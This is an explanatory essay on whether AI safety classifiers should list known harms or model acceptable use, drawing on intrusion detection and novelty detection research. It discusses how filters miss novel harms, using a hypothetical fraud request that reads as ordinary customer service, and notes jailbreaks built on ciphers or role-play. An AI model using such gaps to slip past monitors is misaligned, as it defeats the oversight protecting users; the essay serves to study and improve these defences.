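# Should AI safety classifiers model acceptable behavior or enumerate harms?

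## The two designs and how their errors are counted

A safety classifier is a program that reads what a person sends to an AI system, or what the system writes back, and decides whether to let it through. The main model is usually trained to refuse harmful requests, but that training sometimes fails, so companies run a separate check. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), a comparison of 33 such classifiers, calls them the primary safeguard against misuse in deployed AI applications. Many of these classifiers are language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe, and are usually called guard models.

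There are two ways to build a safety classifier. The first design, a harm list, trains the classifier to recognise specified harms, such as weapons, fraud and self-harm, and passes everything else. Most current filters use this design. The second, an acceptable-region model, is built from examples of acceptable use and blocks whatever lies too far from them. It needs no examples of harm, so in principle it can stop a harm that nobody has thought of yet, but it may also block many harmless but unusual requests.

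### Positions, scores and thresholds

A classifier placed before the main model reads the prompt and can stop a request before the model writes anything, but it has to decide without seeing the reply. A classifier placed after the model reads the finished reply, though if the service streams its text, the user may have read half of it by then. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes a single classifier that can do either job. A classifier can also check the reply while the model is still writing it. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) ran their filter as often as every 20 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), so that the system could stop an unsafe reply partway through.

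In any of these positions, the classifier outputs a score, typically between 0 and 1, and the operator picks a threshold above which the system acts. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent harm-list classifier that gives each message 14 scores, one per category of harm, and flags the message if any of them reaches 0.5. Operators can raise this starting threshold to reduce false alarms or lower it to reduce misses.

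A score of 0.95 often does not mean a 95% chance of harm. In the tests reported in *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), the guard model Qwen3Guard was among the strongest classifiers but still made a comparatively large number of errors with over 90% confidence.

When a classifier flags a request, the system may block it, pass it to a human reviewer or hand it to a weaker model. A legitimate request that is blocked, refused or answered by a weaker model counts as a false refusal.

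### Three requests

Suppose a general chatbot receives three requests. A pupil asks how enzymes break down starch, and someone else asks how to prepare a well-known poison. A third person wants twenty friendly messages asking a parking app's customers to confirm their number plate on a new page. The messages are meant to lure the customers into a fraud that somebody invented last week.

With a harm list, the starch question passes because no category score rises. The poison request scores high under chemical weapons or a similar category, so the system stops it. The result for the parking messages depends on the training examples. The list almost certainly has an entry for fraud, and if the examples under that entry included something similar, the score may be high enough to stop the request. If they didn't, every score stays low and the request goes through. A harm list treats a request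 as safe when it matches no category. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (2026) represents this verdict as "the all-zeros vector".

An acceptable-region model starts from a large collection of ordinary prompts. It turns each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together, and measures how far a new request lies from the collection. The starch question is close to many other homework questions, so it passes. The poison request probably lies far from the collection, in which case the system stops it, even though no example about poison went into the filter. If the parking messages also lie far away, the system stops them too, as the design's supporters hope. But people often ask chatbots to write friendly messages to customers, so the wording of the request may not be unusual, in which case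 the fraud passes here as well.

The two designs also differ in how easily people notice a mistake. If the collection of acceptable prompts is too sparse, the system turns away people with legitimate requests, and they complain. A harm missing from the harm list gets through without any visible sign. Partly for this reason, designers of computer access controls have long preferred to list what is permitted. The advantage is only partial, because an acceptable-region model would also let the parking messages through unnoticed.

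### Training examples and the default rule

The builder of a classifier makes two separate choices, though people often treat them as one. The first is whether the classifier learns from harmful examples, harmless examples or both. The second is the default rule, which is what the system does with an input unlike anything it was built on. A harm list lets such an input through, while an acceptable-region model stops it.

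Adding harmless examples to the training data does not change the default. The training data for Iris includes safe records, labeled zero in all 14 categories, and Iris is still a harm list. The training set in *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) has harmful prompts, benign look-alikes (harmless requests that share words or subject with harmful ones) and everyday prompts from 17 areas such as education and programming. The look-alikes reduce false flags near the edge of each harm, and the everyday prompts reduce them on ordinary traffic. But a prompt unlike any of the training examples still gets a score, and the training does not determine what that score should be.

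If harmful examples are red dots in one corner of a sheet of paper and harmless examples are blue dots in another, ordinary training on both finds a line that separates them. The line doesn't show how far either region extends. A new dot in an empty third corner still falls on one side, and which side depends on the angle at which the line happened to run. A one-class classifier, the usual basis for an acceptable-region model, instead draws a closed curve around the blue dots. Open-set recognition sorts inputs into several known classes or answers "none of these". A builder can also run both kinds of check together, as Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) do in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*.

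There is good evidence that the angle of the line is largely luck. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, on the same data to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on familiar kinds of sentence. But they scored anywhere from 0% to 66.2% on one unfamiliar kind, which required recognizing that "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply that the lawyer visited the doctor. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found a similar spread in medical imaging, health records and other fields. Their explanation is that many different predictors do equally well on familiar data, so training that checks only familiar data picks one of them arbitrarily.

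An operator also can't count on low confidence to flag unfamiliar inputs. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that, for a common type of neural network, moving far enough from the training data in almost any direction pushes the confidence in some class towards 100%. The proof requires inputs that can grow without limit and doesn't cover the architecture of today's language models, so it is only a reason to suspect that text classifiers have the same problem.

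The most direct evidence on harmful prompts comes from *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025). They trained small classifiers, which read a language model's internal states, on one set of harmful prompts and one set of harmless ones. Accuracy exceeded 98% on further prompts from the same sets, but the classifiers caught only between 0% and 30.5% of the prompts in HarmBench, a different collection of harmful requests. They also had a language model rewrite harmful prompts into harmless ones with the same sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Classifiers trained on the original harmful prompts flagged between 63% and 92% of these rewrites, so they had evidently learned to recognize phrasing. These were simple classifiers with narrow training data, and a modern guard model learns from far more, so I would not assume the percentages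 apply to one. The experiment does show that a classifier can be nearly perfect on familiar prompts while having learned almost nothing about harm.

### Recall, false positives and two summary figures

Recall is the share of harmful inputs that a classifier flags. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. Suppose a test has three harmful prompts, with scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four harmless ones, with scores of 0.6, 0.45, 0.2 and 0.1. A threshold of 0.5 flags two of the three harmful prompts and one of the four harmless ones, so recall is 67% and the FPR is 25%. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 raises recall to 100% and the FPR to 50%.

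Because of this trade-off, a recall figure means little without the FPR. Ovalle and colleagues compare Iris with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general-purpose model used as a filter with a written policy. On requests, Iris scores 88.8% and DeepSeek 88.5% on F1, which combines recall with the share of flags that are correct. But when each may flag at most 5% of safe requests, Iris catches 78.6% of the harmful ones and DeepSeek catches 46.6%.

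FPR@95 is the FPR when the threshold is set to catch 95% of harmful inputs. With 200 harmful and 1,000 harmless test prompts, the tester lowers the threshold until the classifier catches 190 of the 200. If 30 of the harmless prompts now score above the threshold, FPR@95 is 3%. AUROC does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a random harmful input scores higher than a random harmless one, so random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. In the tiny test above, the harmful prompt scores higher in 10 of the 12 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83.

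An FPR also depends on which harmless prompts are used to measure it. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) set each monitor's threshold to flag 1% of ordinary prompts from one public collection of chatbot conversations. The same thresholds flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of ordinary prompts from another such collection.

Small tests also make low FPRs hard to measure. In BELLS-O, the leading input filters caught 93% to 95% of the harmful prompts and flagged 0% to 1.7% of the 300 harmless ones, which were all clear-cut cases. A filter with a true FPR of 1% would have about a one in twenty chance of flagging none of 300 harmless prompts, so a measured 0% is weak evidence that the true rate is 0.1% rather than 1%. On real traffic, a filter with the higher rate would wrongly flag ten times as many harmless prompts.

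### When harm is rare

Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, an assumed rate meant to represent a severe and uncommon harm. A classifier with 95% recall catches 95 of the harmful requests. With an FPR of 1%, it also flags about 10,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. The table keeps recall at 95% and changes only the FPR.

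| FPR | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 95 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 95 | about 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 95 | about 100 | 49% |
| 0.001% | 95 | about 10 | 90% |

The last column depends almost entirely on the FPR. Perfect recall would add five correct flags to each row, which would barely change that column in the first two rows.

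Axelsson (2000) brought this arithmetic to computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. The base-rate fallacy is ignoring how rare something is when interpreting a positive test. Axelsson imagined a small computer installation that logs 1,000,000 records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting about ten records. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If it catches 70% of intrusions at the same false alarm rate, that share only falls to 58%. But at a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2% of alarms are real even with perfect detection, and Axelsson expected that nobody would care about the alarms by then.

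AUROC does not depend on how common harm is, so it does not show how many false alerts a detector will raise for each true one. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) illustrates this with a hypothetical deployment, and *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) does so with a real detector. That detector had a respectable AUROC of 0.879, but with attacks at 2% of cases and a threshold meant to catch 80% of them, it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one.

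The base rate depends heavily on what one counts as harm. In *ShareChat* (2025), a dataset of chatbot conversations, 6.8% to 9.7% contained toxic text from the user, depending on the detection tool. At a rate of 8%, about 89% of the flags from a classifier with 95% recall and a 1% FPR would be correct. The same classifier can therefore be usable against insults but nearly useless for finding people who want to make a nerve agent. For this reason, *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial moderation service, reports the share of correct flags at several assumed rates of harm.

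How much a low share matters depends on what happens to flagged requests. If human reviewers check every flag, then at the rates in the first row of the table they read over 100 harmless requests for every harmful one. If the system blocks flagged requests automatically, it refuses one in a hundred legitimate requests. An operator might accept that to stop a mass poisoning, but surely not to stop rude jokes.

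### What has to be true for each design to work

A harm list works if future harms resemble past ones. A classifier that has learned from a hundred kinds of fraud may well recognise the next kind, and defining the category broadly helps. That assumption fails when a new harm shares neither subject nor phrasing with the examples, and attackers have reason to look for such gaps. Ganguly and colleagues argue against harm lists on the grounds that an attacker has to find only one new form of prompt, while the defender has to keep extending the list.

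An acceptable-region model works only if harmful inputs are unusual and harmless inputs are usual. Ganguly and colleagues argue that legitimate requests occupy a fairly concentrated region of the embedding space, and that adversarial prompts have to depart from natural language patterns to work. The claim about adversarial prompts is plausible for jailbreaks (prompts built to trick a model out of its safety training) that rely on ciphers or strange role-play. It is much less plausible for the parking messages, which work as fraud because they read like ordinary customer service.

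The assumption also requires harmless requests to fall inside the acceptable region. Because harm is rare, even a small share of exceptions can produce more false flags than correct ones. If one harmless request in 200 is unusual enough to fall outside the region, a classifier screening 1,000,000 chatbot requests, 100 of them harmful, produces about 5,000 false flags and at most 100 correct ones.

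## Network intrusion detection: attack signatures against models of normal traffic

Computer security researchers have compared these two designs since the 1980s. An intrusion detection system monitors a network or a single computer and alerts an operator to signs of a break-in. Signature detection uses a harm list, in which engineers write a rule for each known attack. Anomaly detection uses an acceptable-region model built from a record of normal activity.

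*How It's Made* (Teuwen, Zambon and Allodi, 2026) gives two signatures for detecting a "phpinfo" page, which reveals a web server's configuration to anyone who opens it. The first looks for "/phpinfo." in the requested address, so it fires even when the server has no such page and misses a copy stored under another name. The second avoids both errors by looking for "phpinfo" in the title of the page the server returns. A signature can therefore cover more than the exact attack its author saw, but somebody has to know about that kind of attack first.

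Dorothy Denning's *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987) proposed a general way to detect intrusions without prior knowledge of specific attacks. Denning hypothesized that people who exploit a weakness in a system will use the system abnormally. Someone guessing passwords causes many failed logins, and someone using a stolen account may log in at odd hours. The detector keeps a profile of each user's past activity and compares new activity with it. One of Denning's tests flags any count that lies more than a chosen number of standard deviations from its past average. At four standard deviations, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees only that at most 1 normal value in 16 is flagged. The actual false alarm rate is usually much lower, but in Axelsson's example it had to be about 1 in 100,000 for most alarms to be real.

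### Learning what a program normally does

*A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues, 1996) describes an anomaly detector simple enough to work through by hand. A running program uses system calls to get services from the operating system, such as "open" to open a file or "mmap" to map one into memory. Forrest and colleagues recorded the order of these calls during normal runs and ignored almost everything else, including which files the program opened.

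In the paper's toy example, a normal run makes eight system calls: open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close. For each call, the detector records which calls came one, two and three places later.

| Call | One place later | Two places later | Three places later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| open | read, getrlimit | mmap | mmap, close |
| read | mmap | mmap | open |
| mmap | mmap, open, close | open, getrlimit | getrlimit, mmap |
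| getrlimit | mmap | close | |

Suppose a new run is identical except that its fourth call is "open" instead of "mmap". This change creates four pairings that aren't in the table. The first "open" now has another "open" three places later, "read" has an "open" two places later, and the substituted "open" has "open" directly after it and "getrlimit" two places after it. The run contains 18 pairings in all, so the four mismatches give a score of 22%.

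The real experiments used longer windows, of up to 11 calls, and concentrated on sendmail, a program that delivers email. Forrest and colleagues sent 112 artificial messages chosen to cover the range of sendmail's normal behavior. Sendmail made over 1.5 million system calls in response, but with a window of six, these contained only about 1,500 distinct pairings. Almost no new pairings appeared after roughly the first 3,000 calls. Forrest and colleagues attributed this regularity to the program's code, which mostly stays the same from one run to the next.

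They then ran attacks that the detector had no examples of. The scores below are for a window of 11.

| Event | Unfamiliar sequences |
| --- | --- |
| Attack that appends text to a protected file | 5.2% |
| Attack that overflows sendmail's memory, four runs | 1.7% to 5.3% |
| Attack on the printing program lpr | 2.2% |
| Attack through an old "decode" mail alias | 0.3% |
| Two attacks that failed | 0.6% and 2.7% |
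| Two mail accounts that forward to each other | 2.3% |

Every attack deviated from the record of normal behavior, which is impressive for such a crude record. But the forwarding loop in the last row is a configuration mistake, and it scored higher than the "decode" attack and one run of the memory attack. Any threshold low enough to catch the "decode" attack would also flag the loop.

The experiment also doesn't give a false positive rate. Forrest and colleagues added every mismatch from their normal messages to the database, so those messages were guaranteed to score zero, and they had not yet tried the method on a busy mail server. For a follow-up paper, *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls* (1998), Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji also collected normal behavior from live use.

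Forrest and colleagues expected their method to miss some attacks. An attacker may steal a file just before a program restricts access to it, while the program makes its usual calls. An intruder who logs in to someone else's account would probably escape detection too. Like the fraudulent parking messages, these attacks look normal in the features that a detector measures.

### Ranum's count

In *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security*, Marcus Ranum (2005) argued against listing harms, mainly because harmful programs far outnumber the legitimate ones on a given computer. Ranum used "default permit" to mean allowing whatever nobody has forbidden. Early network managers blocked a few risky services and allowed the rest, so whenever a hole was discovered in another service, they had to block it before attackers got in. "Enumerating badness" is the related habit of listing every known danger.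 A typical antivirus package at the time recognized more than 75,000 viruses, while Ranum's own computer had about 30 legitimate programs. Allowing only those 30 takes far less work than listing the viruses, and it also stops viruses that nobody has written yet.

Ranum described two successes from practice. A banking website diverted every request that didn't match a complete list of correctly formed addresses, and this approach "withstood the test of time quite well". A log-analysis tool discarded entries Ranum already knew were uninteresting and showed the administrator the rest, which revealed errors Ranum would never have thought to look for. These are an advocate's anecdotes, but they suggest conditions that suit the approach. The bank could list every valid address because its own site defined them. The log tool only displayed entries for a person to review, so a false alarm took little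 time to read.

Ranum's count compares the programs one machine needs with the viruses that exist anywhere, which is the right comparison for somebody who manages one machine. But a company that maintains a single list for all its customers has to cover every legitimate program any of them might run. Carey Nachenberg of the antivirus company Symantec, quoted in Silicon UK's *Whitelisting is good for ATMs, not so good for humans*, said that users install millions of legitimate applications a day from hundreds of thousands of vendors, so almost nobody could keep such a list complete. Symantec had a product to defend, but the point about scale seems right. A reader commenting on Bruce Schneier's *Whitelisting vs. Blacklisting* (2011) went further and wrote, without giving figures, that legitimate program files outnumber malicious ones by orders of magnitude according to the list vendors' own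 data.

The operator of a general chatbot is in the same position as that company, but has an added difficulty. A program is a fixed file, so a reviewer can check it once and software can recognize exact copies afterwards. People rarely write a long request in the same words twice, so the operator can't approve requests one by one and needs a model that judges similarity, which will make mistakes. Legitimate requests also cover almost every subject that people care about, and there are surely more kinds of them than of harmful requests. Ranum's count therefore probably favors listing the harms for a general chatbot. His other argument, that a harm list doesn't protect its owner from anything not yet on it, doesn't depend on the count and still applies.

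### Why operators rarely used anomaly detection

By 2010, researchers had been publishing anomaly detectors for more than two decades, but network operators rarely ran them. Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson (2010) tried to explain why in *Outside the Closed World*. They argued that finding attacks is harder for machine learning than tasks where it had succeeded, such as recommending products, because learning algorithms are much better at recognizing familiar patterns than at finding new ones.

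Errors also matter more in intrusion detection than in product recommendation, where a shop that suggests the wrong book loses almost nothing. A false alarm takes up an analyst's time, and a missed intrusion can do serious damage.

Normal traffic is also hard to model because it varies so much. The volume, the mix of applications and the length of connections can change sharply within hours for innocent reasons. Sendmail behaves consistently because its code stays the same, but network traffic depends on what thousands of people are doing. Chatbot traffic is more like network traffic in this respect. Normal activity also changes over time, and the survey *Generative AI and Federated Learning for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) still lists changes in benign behavior as a source of false positives.

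Even when a detector correctly reports that activity is abnormal, the operator still needs to know whether it is an attack. Sommer and Paxson called this the semantic gap. The answer can depend on local policy. Heavy file sharing, for example, might break the rules at a bank but be normal in a student residence.

Finally, Sommer and Paxson complained about test data. Real traffic contains private information, so organizations seldom share it, and researchers relied on simulated data that was already about ten years old. Newer datasets have not solved the problem. *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Campos, 2026) tested standard classifiers on a popular dataset from 2017. The best F1 score for telling attacks from harmless traffic was about 0.997 when Campos split records randomly between the training and test sets, but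 0.596 when Campos held out whole attack campaigns. A single campaign generates many similar records, so a random split puts near-copies of the test records in the training set.

Faults in the data caused part of that drop, since the best score in the same held-out test was 0.949 on a version with corrected labels and traffic records. Campos's classifiers also learned from labeled attacks, so they are closer to harm lists than to anomaly detectors. But Campos cites a study by Verkerken and colleagues in which four methods that needed no attack labels did well within each of two datasets and worse when moved from one to the other. A model of normal traffic on one network may describe another network poorly.

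### Narrower tasks and cheaper errors

Sommer and Paxson advised researchers to aim each detector at a narrow, well-understood task, which reduces the variety of normal activity the detector must model and makes its alerts easier to interpret.

Another way to deal with false alarms is to make them less disruptive. Somayaji and Forrest's *Automated Response Using System-Call Delays* built the 1996 idea into pH, a system that delays or aborts a program's unusual system calls. A legitimate program can usually tolerate a short delay, so pH can act on weaker evidence than shutting the program down would require. The nearest equivalent for a chatbot is probably to hand a doubtful request to a weaker model.

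Program allowlisting avoids learned judgments. An administrator lists the programs that may run, and the computer refuses the rest. Schneier thought this made sense for constrained machines, such as those in hotel lobbies, where guests need a browser and a few business applications, but he wrote that applications on general-purpose computers were too varied for it. A commenter from the electric power industry described trouble even on control systems that run only a handful of programs, because their old code loads extra components as it runs and the allowlisting products handled this badly.

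The iPhone is a harder case for the view that allowlists suit only small, fixed sets. Apple's list of approved apps was long and kept growing, and Schneier noted that Apple's control over apps hadn't seemed to hurt sales. But Apple could review a program once for all its customers, and developers had a reason to submit their work and wait. Chatbot users won't wait days for each question to be approved. An assistant that answers only questions about train times is closer to the hotel computer.

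### What operators run now

Signatures are still among the most widely deployed approaches, according to the review *Network Intrusion Detection* (2025). Operators often combine a signature engine such as Suricata or Snort with Zeek, which records the surrounding activity. Hybrid systems that add machine learning have appeared since the mid-2010s. Researchers studying attacks on individual computers still tend to favor anomaly detection and machine learning, according to *Evolution of Log-Based Detection Rules in Public Repositories* (2026), which also cites evidence that evaluations often leave out the constraints of real deployments.

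Signatures can be extremely noisy in practice, which makes it doubtful that they won because they raise few false alarms, although the 2025 review credits them with a low false positive rate on known threats. *Ruling the Unruly* (Teuwen, Mulders and colleagues, 2025) examined about 30 million alerts from Suricata rules at two organizations over 390 days. Their shared security center recorded 42 incidents, or about one for every 700,000 alerts. An anomaly detector with that record would look hopeless, even though the ratio overstates the problem somewhat. One event can trigger many alerts, the center counted only successful attacks as incidents, and the data included rules that it had already switched off as too noisy.

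A more likely advantage of signatures is that people can repair them. A minority of the rules caused most of the alerts, and an engineer can read a noisy rule, see why it fires and rewrite it or switch it off. An anomaly score is much harder to correct this way. However, Teuwen, Mulders and colleagues found that rules matching a general characteristic of an attack, which engineers write to catch more variants, created significantly more unnecessary work. Broadening a harm list therefore increases false positives too.

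Signatures also continue to miss attacks. *ML Defender (aRGus NDR)* (2026), written by the developers of a competing detector, reports that none of 50,010 current Suricata rules detected 15-year-old traffic from Neris, a botnet (a network of hijacked computers). A test on one botnet is weak evidence about the rules' overall detection rate, but it shows that a very long list can still omit an old, publicly documented harm.

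More skilled rule-writers might not help much. For *How It's Made*, Teuwen and colleagues ran workshops in which 60 participants wrote 3,146 valid rules from samples of attack traffic. They then ran the rules on hidden tests that included newer and often more complex versions of the same attacks. Participants struggled to write rules that worked beyond the samples they could see, and prior experience had little effect on rule quality. Teuwen and colleagues concluded that rule-writers need more labeled examples, but there are none for attacks that haven't happened yet.

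## One-class and open-set methods in image recognition

Image recognition researchers can create unseen cases for testing, which writers of attack signatures lack. They train a classifier on pictures of some things, hold back pictures of others, and check whether it flags the held-back pictures as new. These tests take little work because public image collections are already labeled. Researchers therefore tried many methods of novelty detection (flagging inputs unlike those seen before) on images, and builders of text filters later borrowed them.

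### Drawing a boundary around the examples

A one-class classifier needs a rule for where to draw the closed curve around its examples. Schölkopf and colleagues (2001), in *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*, proposed what is now a standard rule, the one-class support vector machine. It gives a new input x the score

f(x) = Σ αᵢ k(xᵢ, x) − ρ

and accepts x if the score is at least zero. Here k measures how similar x is to the training example xᵢ. A common choice is exp(−‖xᵢ − x‖²/c), which equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The αᵢ are weights, most of them usually zero. In words, the method adds up the weighted similarity of x to the examples and accepts x if the total reaches ρ.

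Training finds the weights and ρ by solving this problem for n examples:

minimize ½‖w‖² − ρ + (1/νn) Σ ξᵢ, subject to w·Φ(xᵢ) ≥ ρ − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0

The function Φ maps each example to a point in a new space, and w·Φ(xᵢ) is the example's total similarity from the first formula. Each ξᵢ is how far example i falls short of ρ. The first two terms favor a tight boundary, and the last term penalizes each training example left outside it.

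The number ν, between 0 and 1, controls that penalty. At most a fraction ν of the training examples can end up outside the boundary, so with 10,000 harmless prompts and ν set to 0.01, the boundary excludes no more than 100 of them. New harmless prompts from the same source should fall outside at roughly the same rate, which makes ν an approximate target for the false positive rate. No setting does the same for recall, because the training data contains no harmful examples. Their absence also makes c hard to choose. A small c makes the boundary fit individual examples too closely and reject ordinary variation, while a large c makes it loose.

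Tax and Duin (2004), in *Support Vector Data Description*, put a sphere around the examples instead. Training looks for a center a and a radius R that

minimize R² + C Σ ξᵢ, subject to ‖Φ(xᵢ) − a‖² ≤ R² + ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0

The sphere should be as small as possible, but it may leave out a stray example for a penalty set by C. Otherwise, a single mislabeled example could stretch the sphere over a large empty region. With the similarity measure above and matching settings, the two methods draw the same boundary. Tax and Duin also showed that a builder can tighten the sphere with any available negative examples.

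### Counting the spread of the data

A simpler detector measures how far an input lies from the average of the examples. Plain distance treats every direction alike, even though data usually vary more in some directions than in others. Mahalanobis distance corrects for this:

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here μ is the average of the examples, and Σ is now their covariance matrix, which records how much each measurement varies and how the measurements vary together.

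Suppose a detector records people's height and arm span in standard deviations from the average, and the two have a correlation of 0.9. The formula then becomes d² = (h² + s² − 1.8hs)/0.19, where h is height and s is arm span.

| Person | Plain distance from average | Mahalanobis distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tall with long arms (h = 2, s = 2) | 2.83 | 2.05 |
| Fairly tall with short arms (h = 1, s = −1) | 1.41 | 4.47 |

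The second person is closer to the average in plain distance but has a much rarer build. If both measurements follow a bell curve, about one person in 8 has a larger Mahalanobis distance from the average than the first person, and about one in 22,000 has a larger distance than the second.

In an image classifier, the measurements are usually the numbers in the network's second-to-last layer, called features. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes the common version of the method. It averages the features of each class, such as cats or trucks, and scores a new picture by its Mahalanobis distance to the nearest average. A picture far from every average counts as unfamiliar.

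### Open-space risk and OpenMax

Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues (2013), in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, turned the problem of unknown classes into a quantity that training can minimize. Let f(x) be 1 where a classifier assigns x to a known class and 0 elsewhere. Open-space risk is then

R(f) = ∫ₒ f(x) dx / ∫ₛ f(x) dx

where o is the open space far from all training examples and s is a large region that contains both the open space and the examples. The formula gives the share of the accepted region that lies far from anything the classifier has seen. Training minimizes this risk together with the ordinary error on the examples.

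To apply the formula to the sheet of red and blue dots, suppose the sheet measures 600 square centimeters and the area near the blue dots covers 30. If a straight line assigns half the sheet to blue, 270 of those 300 square centimeters are open space, so the risk is 270/300, or 0.9. If a closed curve encloses the 30 square centimeters and another 6 around them, the risk is 6/36, or about 0.17.

A classifier with low open-space risk rarely assigns inputs far from its training data to a known class. A filter that models acceptable behavior would therefore block most of these inputs, while one that lists harms would let them through.

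The definition also leaves open how to measure "far". Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, argued for measuring it in a network's internal features rather than in raw pixels. They were trying to fix a limitation of softmax, the usual last step of a classifier, which turns raw scores v₁, v₂ and so on into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(vᵢ) / Σ exp(vⱼ)

These probabilities add up to 1 over the known classes, so the classifier can't output "none of these". An operator can reject images whose highest probability is low, but Bendale and Boult found that this works for only a small fraction of unknown inputs. It also fails on "fooling" images, which look meaningless to people but get a high probability for some class.

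Their replacement, OpenMax, adds an "unknown" class. For each known class, it averages the score vectors of the training pictures that the network classified correctly. It then fits a Weibull curve, a standard statistical model for extreme values, to the largest distances between those pictures and their average. For a new picture at distance dᵢ from the average of class i, the curve gives a number Fᵢ(dᵢ) between 0 and 1, which is close to 1 if the picture is farther out than nearly all the extreme training examples. OpenMax moves a corresponding part of each leading class's score to the unknown class:

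new vᵢ = vᵢ (1 − aᵢ Fᵢ(dᵢ)), and v₀ = Σ vᵢ aᵢ Fᵢ(dᵢ)

The factor aᵢ is largest for the top-ranked class and decreases for lower-ranked classes. Softmax then runs on the revised scores, including v₀, the score for "unknown".

Suppose a picture scores 5 for cat, 3 for dog and 1 for truck. Softmax gives cat a probability of 87%. If the picture is unusually far from the average cat, with F = 0.9, and OpenMax adjusts only the top class, the cat score drops to 0.5 and "unknown" gets the other 4.5. The probability of "unknown" is then 79%.

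Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on a standard set of photographs plus thousands of fooling images and pictures of unknown classes. OpenMax performed better than a threshold on softmax probabilities. But they expected it to miss unknown classes that closely resemble known ones, such as another species of shark, so they also kept a confidence threshold.

### Density models that preferred the wrong pictures

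A more direct approach is to estimate how probable each input is and reject the improbable ones. Some generative models, which learn to produce pictures like their training data, can also compute a likelihood for any picture. Many researchers expected these likelihoods to be a good test of novelty.

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, then gave it photographs of house numbers from another collection, SVHN. They reported likelihood in bits per dimension, where a lower figure means a more likely photograph.

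| Training pictures | Test pictures | Bits per dimension |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Animals and vehicles | New animals and vehicles | 3.464 |
| Animals and vehicles | House numbers | 2.389 |
| Clothing | New clothing | 2.958 |
| Clothing | Handwritten digits | 1.833 |

Glow, trained on pictures of animals and vehicles, assigned higher likelihood to pictures of house numbers than to new pictures of animals and vehicles. The gap was about 3,300 bits per picture, summed over 3,072 dimensions. Two other types of generative model showed the same pattern, and averaging five separately trained copies of Glow didn't remove it. A model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to animals and vehicles than to new pictures of house numbers.

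Nalisnick and colleagues traced the result to simple statistics. The two collections have similar average pixel values, but house numbers vary less around them. For a restricted version of Glow, they approximated the average advantage of house numbers in log-likelihood as

(1/2σ²) × (12.3 α₁² + 6.5 α₂² + 14.5 α₃²)

The three numbers are the differences in variance between the collections, one for each color channel. The α values depend on the trained network, but their squares can't be negative, so under this approximation more training doesn't reverse the preference. Making photographs grayer also raised their likelihood, and pictures of a single flat color had the highest likelihood.

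Even in much simpler cases, the most likely outcome can be atypical. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but we should expect a sequence with about 600 heads. Each such sequence is less likely than all heads, but there are vastly more of them. Ganguly and colleagues therefore built their prompt filter around typicality.

Likelihood can fail on text too. In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) trained a language model to predict newspaper text one character at a time and used its likelihoods to detect other kinds of text. At a threshold that caught 90% of the other text, it also flagged 99% of the newspaper text. A model that predicted whole words still flagged 48.5%. These models were small by today's standards, so the percentages probably don't apply to current ones.

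### Training on a varied set of outliers

Hendrycks and colleagues were mainly testing a remedy called outlier exposure. The builder collects a large, varied set of inputs that don't belong to any known class and trains the classifier to be unsure about them. For a classifier f, training minimizes

average of −log f(correct label), over ordinary examples + λ × average of H(U; f(x)), over outliers

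The first term is ordinary training, which rewards a high probability for the correct label. In the second term, H is smallest when the classifier spreads its probability evenly over all the labels, and λ sets the term's weight. After training, an outlier is indicated by a low probability for even the most likely label.

The test outliers came from different collections than the training outliers. For example, the classifier for animals and vehicles trained with random web pictures as outliers, and its test outliers included house numbers, textures and artificial noise. The false positive rates below are at thresholds that caught 95% of image outliers and 90% of text outliers.

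| Classifier's normal data | Outliers in training | FPR before | FPR after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) | Web pictures | 34.9% | 9.5% |
| Scenes (Places365) | Pictures from about 22,000 classes | 63.5% | 28.2% |
| Newsgroup posts | Wikipedia sentences | 42.4% | 4.9% |
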